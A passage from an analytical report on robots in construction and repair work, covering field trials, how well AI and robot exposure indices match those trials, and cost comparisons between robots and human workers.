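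The 2026 survey suggests that contractors favour robots that hardly touch the building. BuiltWorlds (2026) found that contractors had adopted Boston Dynamics' robots most, piloted Dusty Robotics' most and rated FieldAI's highest. These companies are known for walking robots, floor-marking machines and navigation software, respectively. Dusty's layout robot fits Ahmoye's description because it is small and does one repetitive job, but its success is no evidence that robots are good at work that needs force. By August, investors had put nearly $1 billion into FieldAI and the excavator companies Bedrock and Gravis, which shows where they expect robots to succeed. That may differ from where contractors have had success.

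The surveys are also unreliable on how fast use is growing. BuiltWorlds' 2026 article reports that 79% of contractors used robots to some degree, up from 29% in 2025, while Construction Briefing gave the 2025 figure as 46%, down from 65% the year before. BuiltWorlds' *Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) describes the latest rise as nearly 45%, which fits neither 2025 figure. In the 2026 survey, 32% of contractors had only tried a robot in a pilot, so about 47% had gone further.

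## Trials in installation and repair, and of general-purpose robots

Drilling and rebar-tying robots do best where a building needs the same action thousands of times. Installation is sometimes that repetitive, as on a solar farm, which may have half a million identical panels in straight rows. Repair rarely is. An old house, for example, may have a single faulty circuit and no wiring diagram. Robots have already done the more repetitive kind of work on real sites.

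### Solar panels

In 2025, the American start-up Luminous Robotics tested a panel-placing robot called LUMI at Goorambat, a solar farm of 500,000 panels in the Australian state of Victoria. The pilot covered one block of 5,000 panels, so the contractor could compare it with blocks that crews had built by hand. According to *Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026), a person unpacked the panels, and the robot, an industrial arm on tracks, found each panel with its cameras, lifted it and set it on the mounting rail. One worker then fastened the panel and another tightened the bolts.

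Luminous's Australian manager, Tenzin Crouch, told Hava that the robot placed 75 panels an hour with a crew of two, and that output per person reached about 3.3 times the manual rate. His figures for a whole shift give a smaller gain. Six people working by hand install 600 to 700 panels a shift, or 100 to 117 each, and the robot might install 450. The gain per person also depends on whether the crew includes the technician Luminous sends with every robot.

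| People counted alongside the robot | Panels per person per shift | Compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers who fasten and tighten | 225 | 1.9 to 2.3 times |
| The same two and the technician | 150 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| The same three and someone to unpack | 113 | 1.0 to 1.1 times |

The last row overstates the labour if one of the two workers also unpacked panels. Labour per panel would also be lower if one technician looked after several robots. Even if the robot saves little labour, it takes over the heaviest part of the job, which matters for injuries.

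Although the Goorambat solar farm is laid out in straight rows, its slopes, dust and changing light sometimes caused errors in the robot's camera readings of panels and rails, and the arm had to try again. Software that had worked indoors in the United States could fail on the farm. Luminous's engineers issued 27 updates in a month, so they, rather than the robot, did much of the adapting to the site. The crew also had to rearrange the pallets of panels, which took two days.

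The farm's owner, Engie, said construction was ahead of schedule with the robots' help, according to PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia* (2025). The panel robot can't have contributed much to this, since its pilot covered 1% of the panels. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, ARENA, is funding further trials until August 2027, with a target of 3.5 megawatts a week from five robots under minimal supervision. Each robot would have to install 1,400 panels a week at Goorambat's 500 watts a panel, which is about three shifts at the pilot's rate, so reducing the supervision is the harder part of the target.

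A robot from another company, Leapting, installed nearly 10,000 panels in ten weeks at Culcairn in New South Wales. *Reducing risk, boosting scale*, a summary by the law firm Hamilton Locke, reports that this was 25% faster than manual crews. Assuming five-day weeks, the robot installed about 200 panels a day, roughly a third of what Crouch expects from six people. The 25% must therefore refer to something narrower, such as output per person or speed while the robot was running.

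### Lift shafts

Before a lift can run, installers fix steel guide rails to the walls of its shaft with brackets and anchor bolts. The lift maker Schindler has a robot, R.I.S.E, that prepares the walls. The Construction Index's *Robots rise at Schindler* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had seven of these robots, which had set about 50,000 bolts on 36 sites.

A crew wheels R.I.S.E to an opening in the shaft, where it hangs from its own winch. It braces itself against the walls, scans the concrete for steel bars, drills each hole and sets the bolt, following a digital layout that staff have prepared for that building. This automates more of the task than on most ceiling-drilling jobs, where crews still fit the anchors by hand. The shaft makes this easier because it has a wall on each side to push against and other trades are unlikely to be working inside. The work is also repetitive.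 Two 100-metre shafts in a Vienna tower needed 942 bolts, according to the construction channel The B1M.

Schindler says that the robot works around the clock and needs no operator, while The Construction Index describes operators who follow the whole process on a tablet. Both can be true because the operators watch the robot and don't steer it, but someone who has to watch a screen can't fit rails at the same time. Construction Management's *Schindler expands fleet of elevator shaft robots* reports that Schindler also claims time savings of up to 40%, which is a best case.

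The robots have been available for about five years, so the whole fleet has averaged about 10,000 bolts a year. That is equivalent to ten high-rise shafts, at around 1,000 bolts each. Schindler uses the machine regularly on commercial jobs, but on a small scale.

### Data-centre cabling

Server racks stand in identical rows on level floors, but the cables behind them vary in how they hang, and a technician replacing one has to reach between the others without loosening them. Meta has tested two double-armed robots from Watney Robotics on this work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing interviews by WIRED, reports that more than a year later the robots were still slower than people and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

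No successful cable-swapping robot exists yet, but one Meta worker estimated that one could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, said there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". Meta's simpler robots, which track inventory, have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot distinguish a green indicator light from a red one.

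Laboratory tests now include the crowding that makes the job hard. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes a board of closely spaced network ports on which a robot must unplug a cable and plug it into the next port. An attempt counts only if the cable is fully seated and no other connection has been disrupted. If only the insertion were scored, a robot could pass even after knocking a neighbouring server offline.

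SoftBank (2025) has avoided the problem by redesigning the rack. The new rack connects power and network automatically when a server slides in, so a robot only has to push the server into place. Owners can choose such a rack for a new data centre, but it doesn't help robots with the cables in existing ones.

### Power lines and gas mains

Power companies often repair lines without switching them off, so that customers keep their supply. The crews wear heavy insulating gear and work at height, which gives the companies a reason to use robots even if they are no faster. Chinese utilities have published several such jobs on 10-kilovolt distribution lines, with different amounts of human control:

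- In Zhenjiang in August 2025, a robot replaced a damaged insulator in 20 minutes. It can locate the wires and plan its own movements, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025).
- In Tianshui in January 2026, an operator remotely controlled a robot as it stripped insulation and fitted grounding rings, China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports.
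- In Beijing in June 2026, workers handed a connecting lead to a robot, which attached it to the line in eight minutes. 李 (2026), in *视频｜太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业*, adds that two people can assemble the machine in five minutes.

These are single jobs that the utilities chose to publicise. The times of 20 minutes and eight minutes probably leave out travel and preparation, and a few successes are weak evidence of how often the robots fail.

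Inspecting and cleaning a power line can be more repetitive than repairing it, but a robot still has to get past the hardware on the line. On 2 December 2026, a Hunan utility ran a de-icing robot along a live 500-kilovolt line for the first time, according to 华声在线's *湖南造“除冰机器人”试验成功* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each bundle on the line has four parallel wires held apart by spacers. The robot clamps the wires between two sets of wheels and passes a spacer by gripping with its front and rear wheels in turn. The trial only simulated de-icing, so it tested the robot's climbing but not its ability to remove ice in a winter wind.

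The State Grid Corporation of China planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (just under $1 billion), according to unnamed sources in Jiemian News' *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. The plan included 5,000 four-legged inspection robots and 500 humanoids for work on live power lines. An order this large would be strong evidence that the company wants such robots, but it would not show that the humanoids can do the repairs.

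Gas companies in Britain and the United States have used CISBOT, a remotely operated robot that travels inside cast-iron gas mains while the gas is flowing. It drills into leaking joints and injects sealant. A crew has to dig down to the main and open it, but the robot can then reach many joints from one pit. The mains may be a century old, but their insides are fairly uniform, with joints at regular intervals. The robot avoids most of the variation in the street above, though the crew still has to deal with it at the pit.

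### Roofs

Shingling a new roof with one large slope resembles installing panels on a solar farm, since the worker repeats a pattern across an open surface. The American start-up Renovate Robotics has developed a prototype that lays asphalt shingles. Replacing an old roof is much less regular. Roofers strip off the old covering, replace rotten boards, and seal around chimneys and skylights. They often don't know how many boards are rotten until the covering is off. Even if a robot laid shingles well, a crew would still have to do these jobs, and perhaps lift the robot onto the roof.

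### An electrician's range of work

An electrician may do work from every part of this range in a single year. The table orders five jobs by how much the worker has to find out on site, and pairs each with the closest robot trial described so far.

| Job | What the electrician has to find out | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Connect identical sockets in a new hotel | Almost nothing | Plugging in cables at a bench |
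| Run conduit and cable through the hotel | Whether another trade has blocked the route | Ceiling drilling, with people doing the rest |
| Replace a failed part in a known place | Whether the part is safe to touch and easy to reach | Power-line repair and data-centre cabling |
| Add a circuit to an occupied flat | What is inside the walls, and when the residents can do without power | None of these trials |
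| Trace a fault behind an old wall | What is wrong, and where | None of these trials |

All five jobs need similar finger work. Mobility becomes harder in the flat, where there is furniture to move and a carpet to protect. The jobs differ most in how much the electrician knows before starting. In the power-line trials, people had already decided which insulator to replace or which lead to attach, whereas an electrician tracing a fault has to work out what the task is.

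Suppose the circuit breaker for a flat's sockets keeps tripping, and the sockets are wired one after another in eight sections. The electrician disconnects the cable halfway along, tests each half, and repeats this on the faulty half. This narrows eight sections to four, then two, then one, so three tests are enough if the fault is always present. If it appears only when the wall is damp, the circuit may pass every test that day. Once the electrician finds the faulty section, they can open the plaster or abandon that cable and run a new one along a different route, and the owner will want a say in which they do.

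A general AI model could plausibly plan those tests and explain the results to a person, and might do both well. A robot working alone would also have to pull out a sofa, free a painted-over socket plate, hold probes steady on the terminals, and stop if the insulation crumbles. It might do each of these only once or twice during the visit, so it would have less chance to learn from its mistakes than a robot installing 5,000 solar panels. A mistake such as cracking an old socket would also make the repair larger.

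Plumbing and heating repairs vary in the same way. Replacing the pump in a familiar boiler is much like replacing an insulator, because the part and its position are known. Finding out why one radiator stays cold may involve an undocumented pipe or a valve that snaps when turned. Plumbers already push cameras down drains to find blockages, which saves digging, but they still have to interpret the picture and clear the pipe.

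### Humanoids on construction sites

A robot with arms, legs and general-purpose software might cope with this variety even if a single-task machine cannot. Shimizu, the builder that developed the Robo-Welder, announced full-scale field trials of such robots in July 2026. At Torch Tower, a skyscraper under construction in Tokyo, a humanoid carrying a camera walked a route set by staff at one metre per second, navigating by itself and assessing conditions along the way. Shimizu is also exploring whether AI models can analyse the footage, according to Southeast Asia Construction's *Japanese contractor Shimizu carries out full-scale field trials of AI robots* (2026).

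The same project's painting robots are separate arms that learn by imitating human painters. The humanoid's reported job was to carry a camera, which four-legged robots already do for other contractors. Walking speed is a poor measure of an inspection. More useful measures would include the distance walked between human interventions and the number of faults the footage helped staff find.

Shimizu chose humanoids because sites change daily and people still do most of the work by hand. DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026) reports that the company expects them to handle several kinds of task, unlike its earlier machines, which repeated programmed movements. *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026) quotes a Shimizu manager, Shinichi Sakamoto, who called robots that make their own decisions on site "a completely new phenomenon". In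 2018, Shimizu executive Masahiro Indo said that robots could handle just 1% of construction work and that reaching even 10% would be a major challenge (Claims Journal, 2018).

Other Japanese trials have been similarly modest. In September 2026, the software company Nossa (2026) had a Unitree R1 humanoid walk around a building site with a 360-degree camera and stream the pictures to people off site. Kawada Technologies has overhauled an older humanoid, HRP-2, as a step towards robots that work beside people in factories and on building sites, according to Báo Xây dựng's *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages* (2025).

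### Would general-purpose robots escape the limits?

The best argument for general-purpose robots is that one machine could do many small jobs after a single set-up. A contractor will not bring in separate robots to drill six holes, paint one wall and fit two brackets. Suppose a refurbishment has ten such jobs, each needing a different single-task machine that takes an hour to deliver, position and check, then half an hour to do the work. The ten machines would need 10 × (1 + 0.5) = 15 hours in total. A general-purpose robot that needs one hour of set-up and takes k times as long on each job would need 1 + 10 × 0.5k hours. It takes less time in total if k is below 2.8, and the contractor has one machine to store and maintain instead of ten.

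A general-purpose robot could also do the steps before and after the main task. The same machine might unpack a solar panel, place it and tighten the bolts, or drill a ceiling and then fit the anchors. Developers also say that experience from one task can help with others, and that results in laboratory tests with new objects and rooms have improved quickly.

But if someone has to prepare the robot separately for every job, ten jobs take 10 × (1 + 0.5k) hours, and the general-purpose robot is faster only if k is below 1, meaning that it beats each specialised machine at its own task. Sceptics can point out that the trials have had trouble removing this preparation. Shimizu's humanoid needed a set route, and LUMI needed 27 software updates for one task on one farm.

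A general-purpose body also has disadvantages that better software will not remove. R.I.S.E can push hard on a drill because it braces itself against the shaft, while a humanoid holding the same drill overhead has to keep its balance. Makers of specialised machines can use the new AI models too, and can ask suppliers to make the work easier for their machines. Luminous is working with manufacturers on fasteners that a robot could push or rivet into place, so it would not need a hand that can tighten bolts.

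Redesign of this kind helps mainly in new construction. Nobody will refit every old house to suit robots, so a capable general-purpose robot would have its greatest advantage over specialised ones in repair. Repair is also the hardest work to prepare for, because an electrician often learns what the job is only after taking off the socket plate.

The hours people spend preparing, correcting and rescuing a robot at each new site would be good evidence for either side. If those hours fell sharply from one site to the next, and stayed low when the task also changed, the robot would be overcoming the limits of single-task machines. Luminous has since taken its robots to another farm to install 10,000 panels, and a count of the software changes they needed there would be a start.

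## Do the scores match the trials?

Robots have drilled ceilings and tied rebar on paid jobs for years, but nobody has sent one to trace a fault behind an old wall. A useful exposure score should generally rank tasks that robots already do above tasks nobody has tried them on. The table below is a small test of this, using twelve O*NET tasks with shortened wording.

The software scores come from the language-model index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. The robot scores come from Sartor and colleagues, whose paper gives ranks for only the 20 most exposed and 20 least exposed of its 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators and operating engineers, who run excavators and similar machines, are among the 20 most exposed. Every other score in these two columns is the average for the worker's job family.

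Anthropic's key findings include no grades for these tasks, but their description of general repair corresponds to E0 and probably covers the last two.

The index scores are published figures, while the demand ratings and trial grades are judgements made for this comparison. A trial grade of 3 means regular paid use, 2 means field trials or first paid jobs on working sites, 1 means a prototype or demonstration, and 0 means no known trial. Each grade is based on the step of the task where robots have progressed furthest, even if people finish the task.

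| Task (occupation) | Software index | Robot index | E grade | Manipulation / mobility / site variability | Best field evidence | Trial grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive pilings to support structures (pile-driver operators) | −1.33 | Rank 1 | – | Low / medium / medium | Contract for dozens of robots, short piles on solar farms | 3 |
| Measure and mark surfaces to lay out work (drywall installers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Low / low / medium | One of contractors' main uses of robots | 3 |
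| Hang steel supports from ceiling joists (plumbers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / high / medium | Robots drill the holes, crews usually fit the anchors | 3 |
| Spread sealing compound between boards (tapers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / medium / medium | Large builders use robots that spray and sand | 3 |
| Lay and align bricks or blocks (brickmasons) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / medium / medium | One firm sells brickwork laid by robots | 3 |
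| Space and fasten together rods in forms (rebar workers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / medium / low | Maker counts over 65 US projects | 3 |
| Bolt steel rails to the walls of lift shafts (lift installers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / high / low | Seven robots have set about 50,000 bolts | 3 |
| Load and move dirt and rocks (operating engineers) | −1.33 | Rank 8 | – | Low / medium / medium | Paid work with nobody in the cab since August 2026 | 2 |
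| Maintain and repair power distribution systems (power-line installers) | −0.84 | +0.92 | – | High / high / medium | Single repairs that utilities publicised | 2 |
| Cover roofs with slate, asphalt or other materials (roofers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | – | Medium / high / high | Prototype that lays shingles | 1 |
| Replace or mend broken pipes (plumbers) | −1.33 | +1.12 | E0 | High / medium / high | None inside buildings | 0 |
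| Locate the cause of an electrical breakdown (electricians) | −1.33 | +1.12 | E0 | High / medium / high | None | 0 |

### Counting the pairs

The twelve tasks form 66 pairs. In 23 of these, both tasks have the same trial grade. The trials rank the tasks in the other 43, and for each of those pairs a score can give the same order as the trials, the opposite order, or a tie. A higher demand rating counts as a prediction that robots have made less progress on the task.

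| Measure | Same order as the trials | Opposite order | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software index | 3 | 7 | 33 |
| Robot index | 14 | 9 | 20 |
| Manipulation rating | 28 | 6 | 9 |
| Mobility rating | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| Site variability rating | 31 | 0 | 12 |

The software index can compare power-line repair with each of the other eleven tasks, but it can't order those eleven among themselves because they all belong to the construction family. It ranks power-line repair above all eleven. The trial results match that ranking for roofing, pipe repair and fault-finding, contradict it for seven tasks, and show a tie between power-line repair and excavation.

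The robot index uses its ranks for pile-driver operators and operating engineers to order 14 pairs, and orders eight correctly. All six errors involve excavation, which the index ranks above tasks such as layout and rebar tying that robots have done commercially for longer. Another nine pairs compare power-line repair with a construction trade. The index orders six of these correctly, but the gap between the family averages, +0.92 and +1.12, is too small to mean much.

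Small changes in judgement make a big difference in a sample this size. If excavators working without an operator count as regular paid use, excavation moves up to grade 3, the six errors become ties, and the robot index is right on 14 pairs and wrong on three. Each task also appears in eleven of the pairs, so 43 pairs are much less evidence than 43 separate tests would be. Using each occupation's own score instead of the family averages could change the totals again.

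Site variability appears to match the trials best by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it because anyone who rates the demands after reading about the trials will tend to rate the untried tasks as difficult. A fair test would be to have tradespeople rate tasks that no robot has attempted, then see which ones robots manage first.

A full count of the pairs that Anthropic's index orders correctly would require its grades for the other ten tasks. If all ten are E1 or higher, the index orders 20 of the 43 pairs, all correctly, because it grades the two repair tasks E0. That would be unsurprising, since the index rates what robots have already done.

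The two published indices are best at separating manual work from office work, and these twelve tasks don't test that either. The software index was not meant to rank building tasks by how well machines do them.

Exposure scores are imperfect even for the technology they were built for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about their use of generative AI. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. Within most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used the technology at all, so people doing very similar work often differed in whether they used it.

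### One automated task in a trade

Hanging pipe supports and mending broken pipes are both plumbers' tasks, so any occupation score gives them the same value. In the trials, robots regularly drill the holes for pipe supports, but none has mended a pipe under a sink.

Averaging also makes the scores look more consistent than they are. Sartor and colleagues' index has a rank correlation of 0.87 with Anthropic's across 22 job families, but only 0.78 across 774 occupations. The correlation would probably be even lower across single tasks, where differences within an occupation no longer cancel out. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a comparison of seven exposure measures in which the measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations, the ones planners care about most.

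A task score can also hide differences between the steps of the task. People usually still fit the anchors and attach the supports, so the table's grade of 3 is generous for the task as a whole.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split compound statements, which helps, but an electrician would object to their grading the diagnosis of a heating fault as purely digital work. In the tripping breaker example, planning the tests is digital work, but someone has to do each test by hand. A split designed for robots would have to account for the worker's movements as well as their reasoning.

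### Statements that omit the setting

The task statement "Drive pilings" covers both a row of short steel posts on an empty solar farm and a 30-metre pile beside a railway bridge. Its grade of 3 is based entirely on solar farms. If the count used bridge foundations instead, and no robot had yet driven piles there, the grade would fall to 0, but the task would still rank first in the robot index. The index would then agree with the trials on nine pairs and contradict them on 18, even though neither the task statement nor the index had changed.

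Rebar has the same problem, since tying robots suit bridge decks but not basements, and the O*NET statement doesn't specify the setting. Lift installation is the only one of the twelve for which a rater can identify the setting, because its statement mentions the walls of shafts.

When a task statement doesn't specify a setting, the rater has to assume one. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article on the study, reports that Anthropic used Claude to assess tasks, working time and robots' abilities, and in some cases inferred an ability from examples of similar work. Such inference is reasonable when the similar work is done in a similar setting, but it could go badly wrong if a rater treated solar piles as evidence about bridge piles.

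Roofing shows how leaving out working conditions can raise a job's score. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, which had no input for heights or loads, rated roofers far more automatable than plumbers. Since then, robots have taken over some of the drilling plumbers do, while roof-shingling robots are still prototypes.

### Why machine operators outrank craft workers

Pile-driver operators and operating engineers score higher on the robot index than any craft worker in the table because an occupation's raw score is a weighted average of ability totals. An ability raises the score if its total is above the job's current average and lowers it if it is below.

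Operators depend on abilities with high totals. Five that matter for running a large machine are depth perception (8.35), control precision (7.39), response orientation (choosing quickly between movements, 7.12), rate control (timing movements, 6.74) and multilimb coordination (5.20). With equal weights, they average 6.96. A craft worker in a cramped space might rely on manual dexterity (7.00), arm-hand steadiness (6.76), bending and reaching (4.89), finger dexterity (4.51) and trunk strength (2.08), which average 5.05. Without trunk strength, that average would rise to 5.79.

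These examples use only some of the 52 abilities, and their weights are invented, but they show where the gap comes from. None of the totals reflects whether a robot can thread a wire into a terminal or kneel under a sink.

Operators may still deserve a high ranking because they already work through machines, a factor the formula leaves out. An excavator already has the necessary reach and force and can cross rough ground, and a computer can work the same controls as its operator. Bedrock adds sensors and a computer to an existing machine, whereas a company that wants to automate plumbing also has to build the robot's body.

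That advantage explains why digging is feasible for robots, but not why it should rank above rebar tying or ceiling drilling. For those tasks the maker built a body, and a simple one was enough because the job repeats one movement thousands of times. The formula has no term for repetition, although it is one of the clearest differences between the tasks with a trial grade of 3 and those with 0 or 1.

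### Trials as a yardstick

Robot makers choose to attempt tasks that look feasible and have many customers, and they have little reason to publish failed pilots. The trials may therefore partly reflect what companies thought worth trying, and a score that doesn't match them might still be accurate about what robots could do.

The objection is strongest for the zeros. The lack of any known trial of electrical fault-finding could mean that robots would fail at it, or only that nobody expects to make money from automating it. Contractors need ceiling holes drilled by the thousand, while a faulty circuit in a flat needs a single visit. Thibault's account of small machines succeeding at repetitive tasks fits either explanation, because repetition makes a job both easier for the robot and more attractive to its maker.

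Unpublished failures distort success rates more than they distort the ranking of tasks. Suppose robots succeed in 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another, and firms publish every success but only one failure in five. The published success rates would be 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.02) = 98% and 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.10) = 83%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 15, but the order stays the same. The order can change if some firms publish a larger share of their failures than others. A third task with a 70% success rate, whose developers published every failure, would rank below the 50% task.

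This matters when comparing academic trials with company announcements. The Dubai researchers counted every failed hole, and the boulder-digging study reported its failures by soil type. Much of the other evidence comes from the firms involved. For example, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) attributed the news of the launch to the company. Someone who compared the two kinds of source without allowing for this difference could conclude that the more carefully studied machine was the worse one.

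The trial grades are partly protected from exaggerated claims, because a 3 depends on customers continuing to pay, not on a reported success rate. Contractors with schedules to keep won't go on hiring a robot just because it did well in a video. Paid use can still mislead when the robot's maker subsidises the job or supplies the staff, as Hilti did in Dubai.

Meta has the money and a strong financial reason to automate the cabling in its data centres, which is a hard task, but the robots it tested were still slower than people. This makes it less likely that the gap between repeated installation and one-off repair exists only because of which tasks companies chose to try automating.

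Selection bias also affects the scores. Raters who judge tasks by known demonstrations learn about robots from publicity, so agreement between Anthropic's grades and the trials would only weakly confirm either. The index of Sartor and colleagues doesn't depend on demonstrations, so its agreement with the trials would be more informative, but its scores for these twelve tasks are hard to defend once the setting changes.

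The trials show that robots have progressed further with repeated work in prepared places than with repairs in old buildings. The table gives bricklaying and drywall finishing the same grade because the trials are too uneven to show which is further along.

### What a better measure would record

A better measure would score a step of a task in a particular setting and keep the numbers behind the score. The Dubai ceiling-drilling study shows how much of this can already be recorded.

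| What to record | Ceiling drilling in Dubai, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Step the robot did | Locating and drilling anchor holes |
| Steps left to people | Fitting the anchors, drilling missed holes |
| Setting | Four upper floors of a skyscraper, other trades present |
| Attempts and failures | 1,537 holes, 96 failed |
| Speed while running | 86.5 seconds per good hole |
| Time the robot ran | 3.86 hours a day |
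| Who operated it | The manufacturer's staff |
| Hours spent preparing the site | No record |
| Result on the next building | Not tested |

The last two rows matter most for building work because they show how well the robot handles a new site, but few trials report them.

The robot's maker should also not choose the test sites. An evaluator could draw 30 addresses at random from a plumbing firm's job list, publish them before the trial so that readers would notice any missing results, and report the outcome at every one. If a robot completed all 30 jobs, its true failure rate would probably be below 10%, because a robot that failed one time in ten would have only a 4% chance of completing them all (0.9³⁰). Thirty successes at sites the maker had picked would not support that conclusion.

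The measure needs data on where people do the work as well as data on robots. Bick and colleagues added questions on generative AI in August 2024 to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that has run since 2020. A similar module could ask tradespeople how many sites they worked on last month, how old the buildings were, how often another crew had changed the place since the day before, and how often they found something that was not on the drawings. Machine logs would be a poor substitute, because an entry for "drilling" would not show whether the work was on a bare slab or in an occupied ward. Bick and colleagues found a similar problem with measures based on chatbot logs, which tend to put too many conversations into generic activities.

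With both halves, a researcher could estimate how much labour robots would save in an occupation:

labour saved = s₁m₁h₁ + s₂m₂h₂ + … + sₙmₙhₙ

As before, s is a task's share of working time and m is the fraction of that time spent in settings where the robot has been shown to work. The new term, h, is the fraction of human labour that the robot removes in those settings, after subtracting the labour people spend on operating it, on preparation and on repairing its mistakes.

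The electrician with mixed work spends 15% of the week drilling ceilings, two-thirds of it in suitable buildings. In Dubai, the robot took 180 seconds of an operator's day for each good hole, compared with 270 seconds by hand in the basement test, so h is about one-third. The labour saved is 0.15 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 3% of the week. The same task would contribute 15 percentage points to a score based only on whether a robot can drill ceilings. Site preparation would lower the 3%, and an operator who could do other work while the robot ran would raise it.

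Collecting these data would be far more expensive than rating task statements. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that rerunning their whole classification with three mid-priced language models would cost under $100, whereas a field trial occupies a crew for days. Evaluators could begin with the few tasks that fill most of a trade's week and test each in two contrasting places, such as a new office floor and an occupied old house. They could also extend the grades in Epoch AI's review to each combination of task and setting, so that pile driving would have one grade on a solar farm and another under a bridge.

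## What a robot's work costs compared with a worker's

A robot can save labour and still cost more than the people it replaces, because someone has to pay for the machine, its upkeep and the work of getting it ready. To compare it with a worker, a firm needs the cost of each unit of output, such as a drilled hole or a packed box:

cost per unit = (hardware + integration + supervision + maintenance + relocation) ÷ units produced

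Each term covers one year. Hardware is the purchase price divided by the number of years the robot lasts. Integration is the cost of fitting the robot to a job, including its tools, its software and the digital plan it follows. Supervision is the pay of the people who operate or watch the robot. Relocation is the cost of transporting the robot to a new site and setting it up there, which happens whenever a construction project ends but may never happen in a factory.

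### Drilling on long and short projects

The prices in this example of a ceiling-drilling robot are made up. The robot costs $150,000 and lasts five years, and maintenance, software and power cost $15,000 a year. Each new project adds $4,000 for integration and $2,000 for relocation. An operator stays with the robot and costs $480 a day. The robot drills 240 good holes a day, compared with an average of 160 and a best day of almost 300 in the Dubai trial. A worker who also costs $480 a day and drills at the hand-drilling speed measured in Dubai makes 107 holes a day, at about $4.50 each.

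| Yearly figures | Long projects, busy | Short projects, busy | Short projects, often idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 of 50 days | 40 of 5 days | 12 of 5 days |
| Hardware | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Maintenance | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Integration | $16,000 | $160,000 | $48,000 |
| Relocation | $8,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 |
| Supervision | $96,000 | $96,000 | $28,800 |
| **Total** | **$165,000** | **$381,000** | **$145,800** |
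| Good holes | 48,000 | 48,000 | 14,400 |
| **Cost per hole** | **$3.44** | **$7.94** | **$10.13** |

On long projects, drilling by robot costs about a quarter less than drilling by hand. On five-day projects it costs far more, even if the robot works 200 days a year, because the $6,000 of preparation is spread over only 1,200 holes. That adds $5 per hole, which is more than the cost of drilling the hole by hand. At these prices, a robot working 200 days a year breaks even on projects of about 16 days, or some 3,800 holes. The Frankfurt office building, with about 16,000 holes, would be well above that, but the American laboratory building, with about 3,000, would fall short.

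The result also depends on speed. At the Dubai average of 160 holes a day, even the long projects would cost $5.16 a hole, more than hand drilling. A contractor might still choose the robot if it shortened the project. Over a 50-day project of 8,000 holes, the robot would add about $5,250 to the cost of drilling. If keeping the site open costs $6,000 a day, finishing one day earlier would cover the difference.

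### What a humanoid costs per hour

Humanoid makers rarely publish what customers pay, but Agility Robotics, an American company, had to disclose more than usual in September 2026, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Its humanoid, Digit, mostly moves plastic boxes called totes in warehouses and factories. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), customers will be able to lease the next version for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. They can also buy it for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years Agility expects a robot to last, leasing would cost about $535,000 and buying about $400,000.

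The cost per hour depends mostly on how long the robot works each week:

| Cost per hour of work | 40 hours a week | 80 hours a week | 120 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | $38 | $19 | $13 |
| Leased | $51 | $26 | $17 |
| Bought, at half a worker's speed | $77 | $38 | $26 |
| Leased, at half a worker's speed | $103 | $51 | $34 |

Agility compares these costs with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. According to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026), a leased Digit that matches the worker's speed has to run about 68 hours a week to be cheaper. The investor Santosh Sankar uses a lower cost for warehouse labour, $24 to $28 an hour, and in *Agility Robotics* (2026) puts the break-even point at 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly two shifts.

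The last two rows matter because Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary by Minevich (2026) with Navin Chaddha, cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that applies to Digit, leased robots would cost more than a worker for the same work, even at 120 hours a week. Purchased robots would cost less at 120 hours but not at 80.

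Much lower estimates usually leave out some costs. The consultancy Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

Many building sites work a single shift, so they would probably use a robot like Digit for fewer hours than warehouses do. They would also pay for deployment more often. If a builder moved a purchased robot to a new project every three months and paid $20,000 each time, deployment would cost $400,000 over five years, more than the robot, its software and its maintenance together.

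What customers will pay would be better evidence than these calculations, but there is little such evidence yet. Agility's net sales in 2025 were $1.8 million, of which $1.1 million came from investors in the company and other related parties, according to Sankar. It also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 leased robots over three years. The buyer receives rights to Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the order doesn't show that the buyer would pay the full price for the robots alone.

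### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

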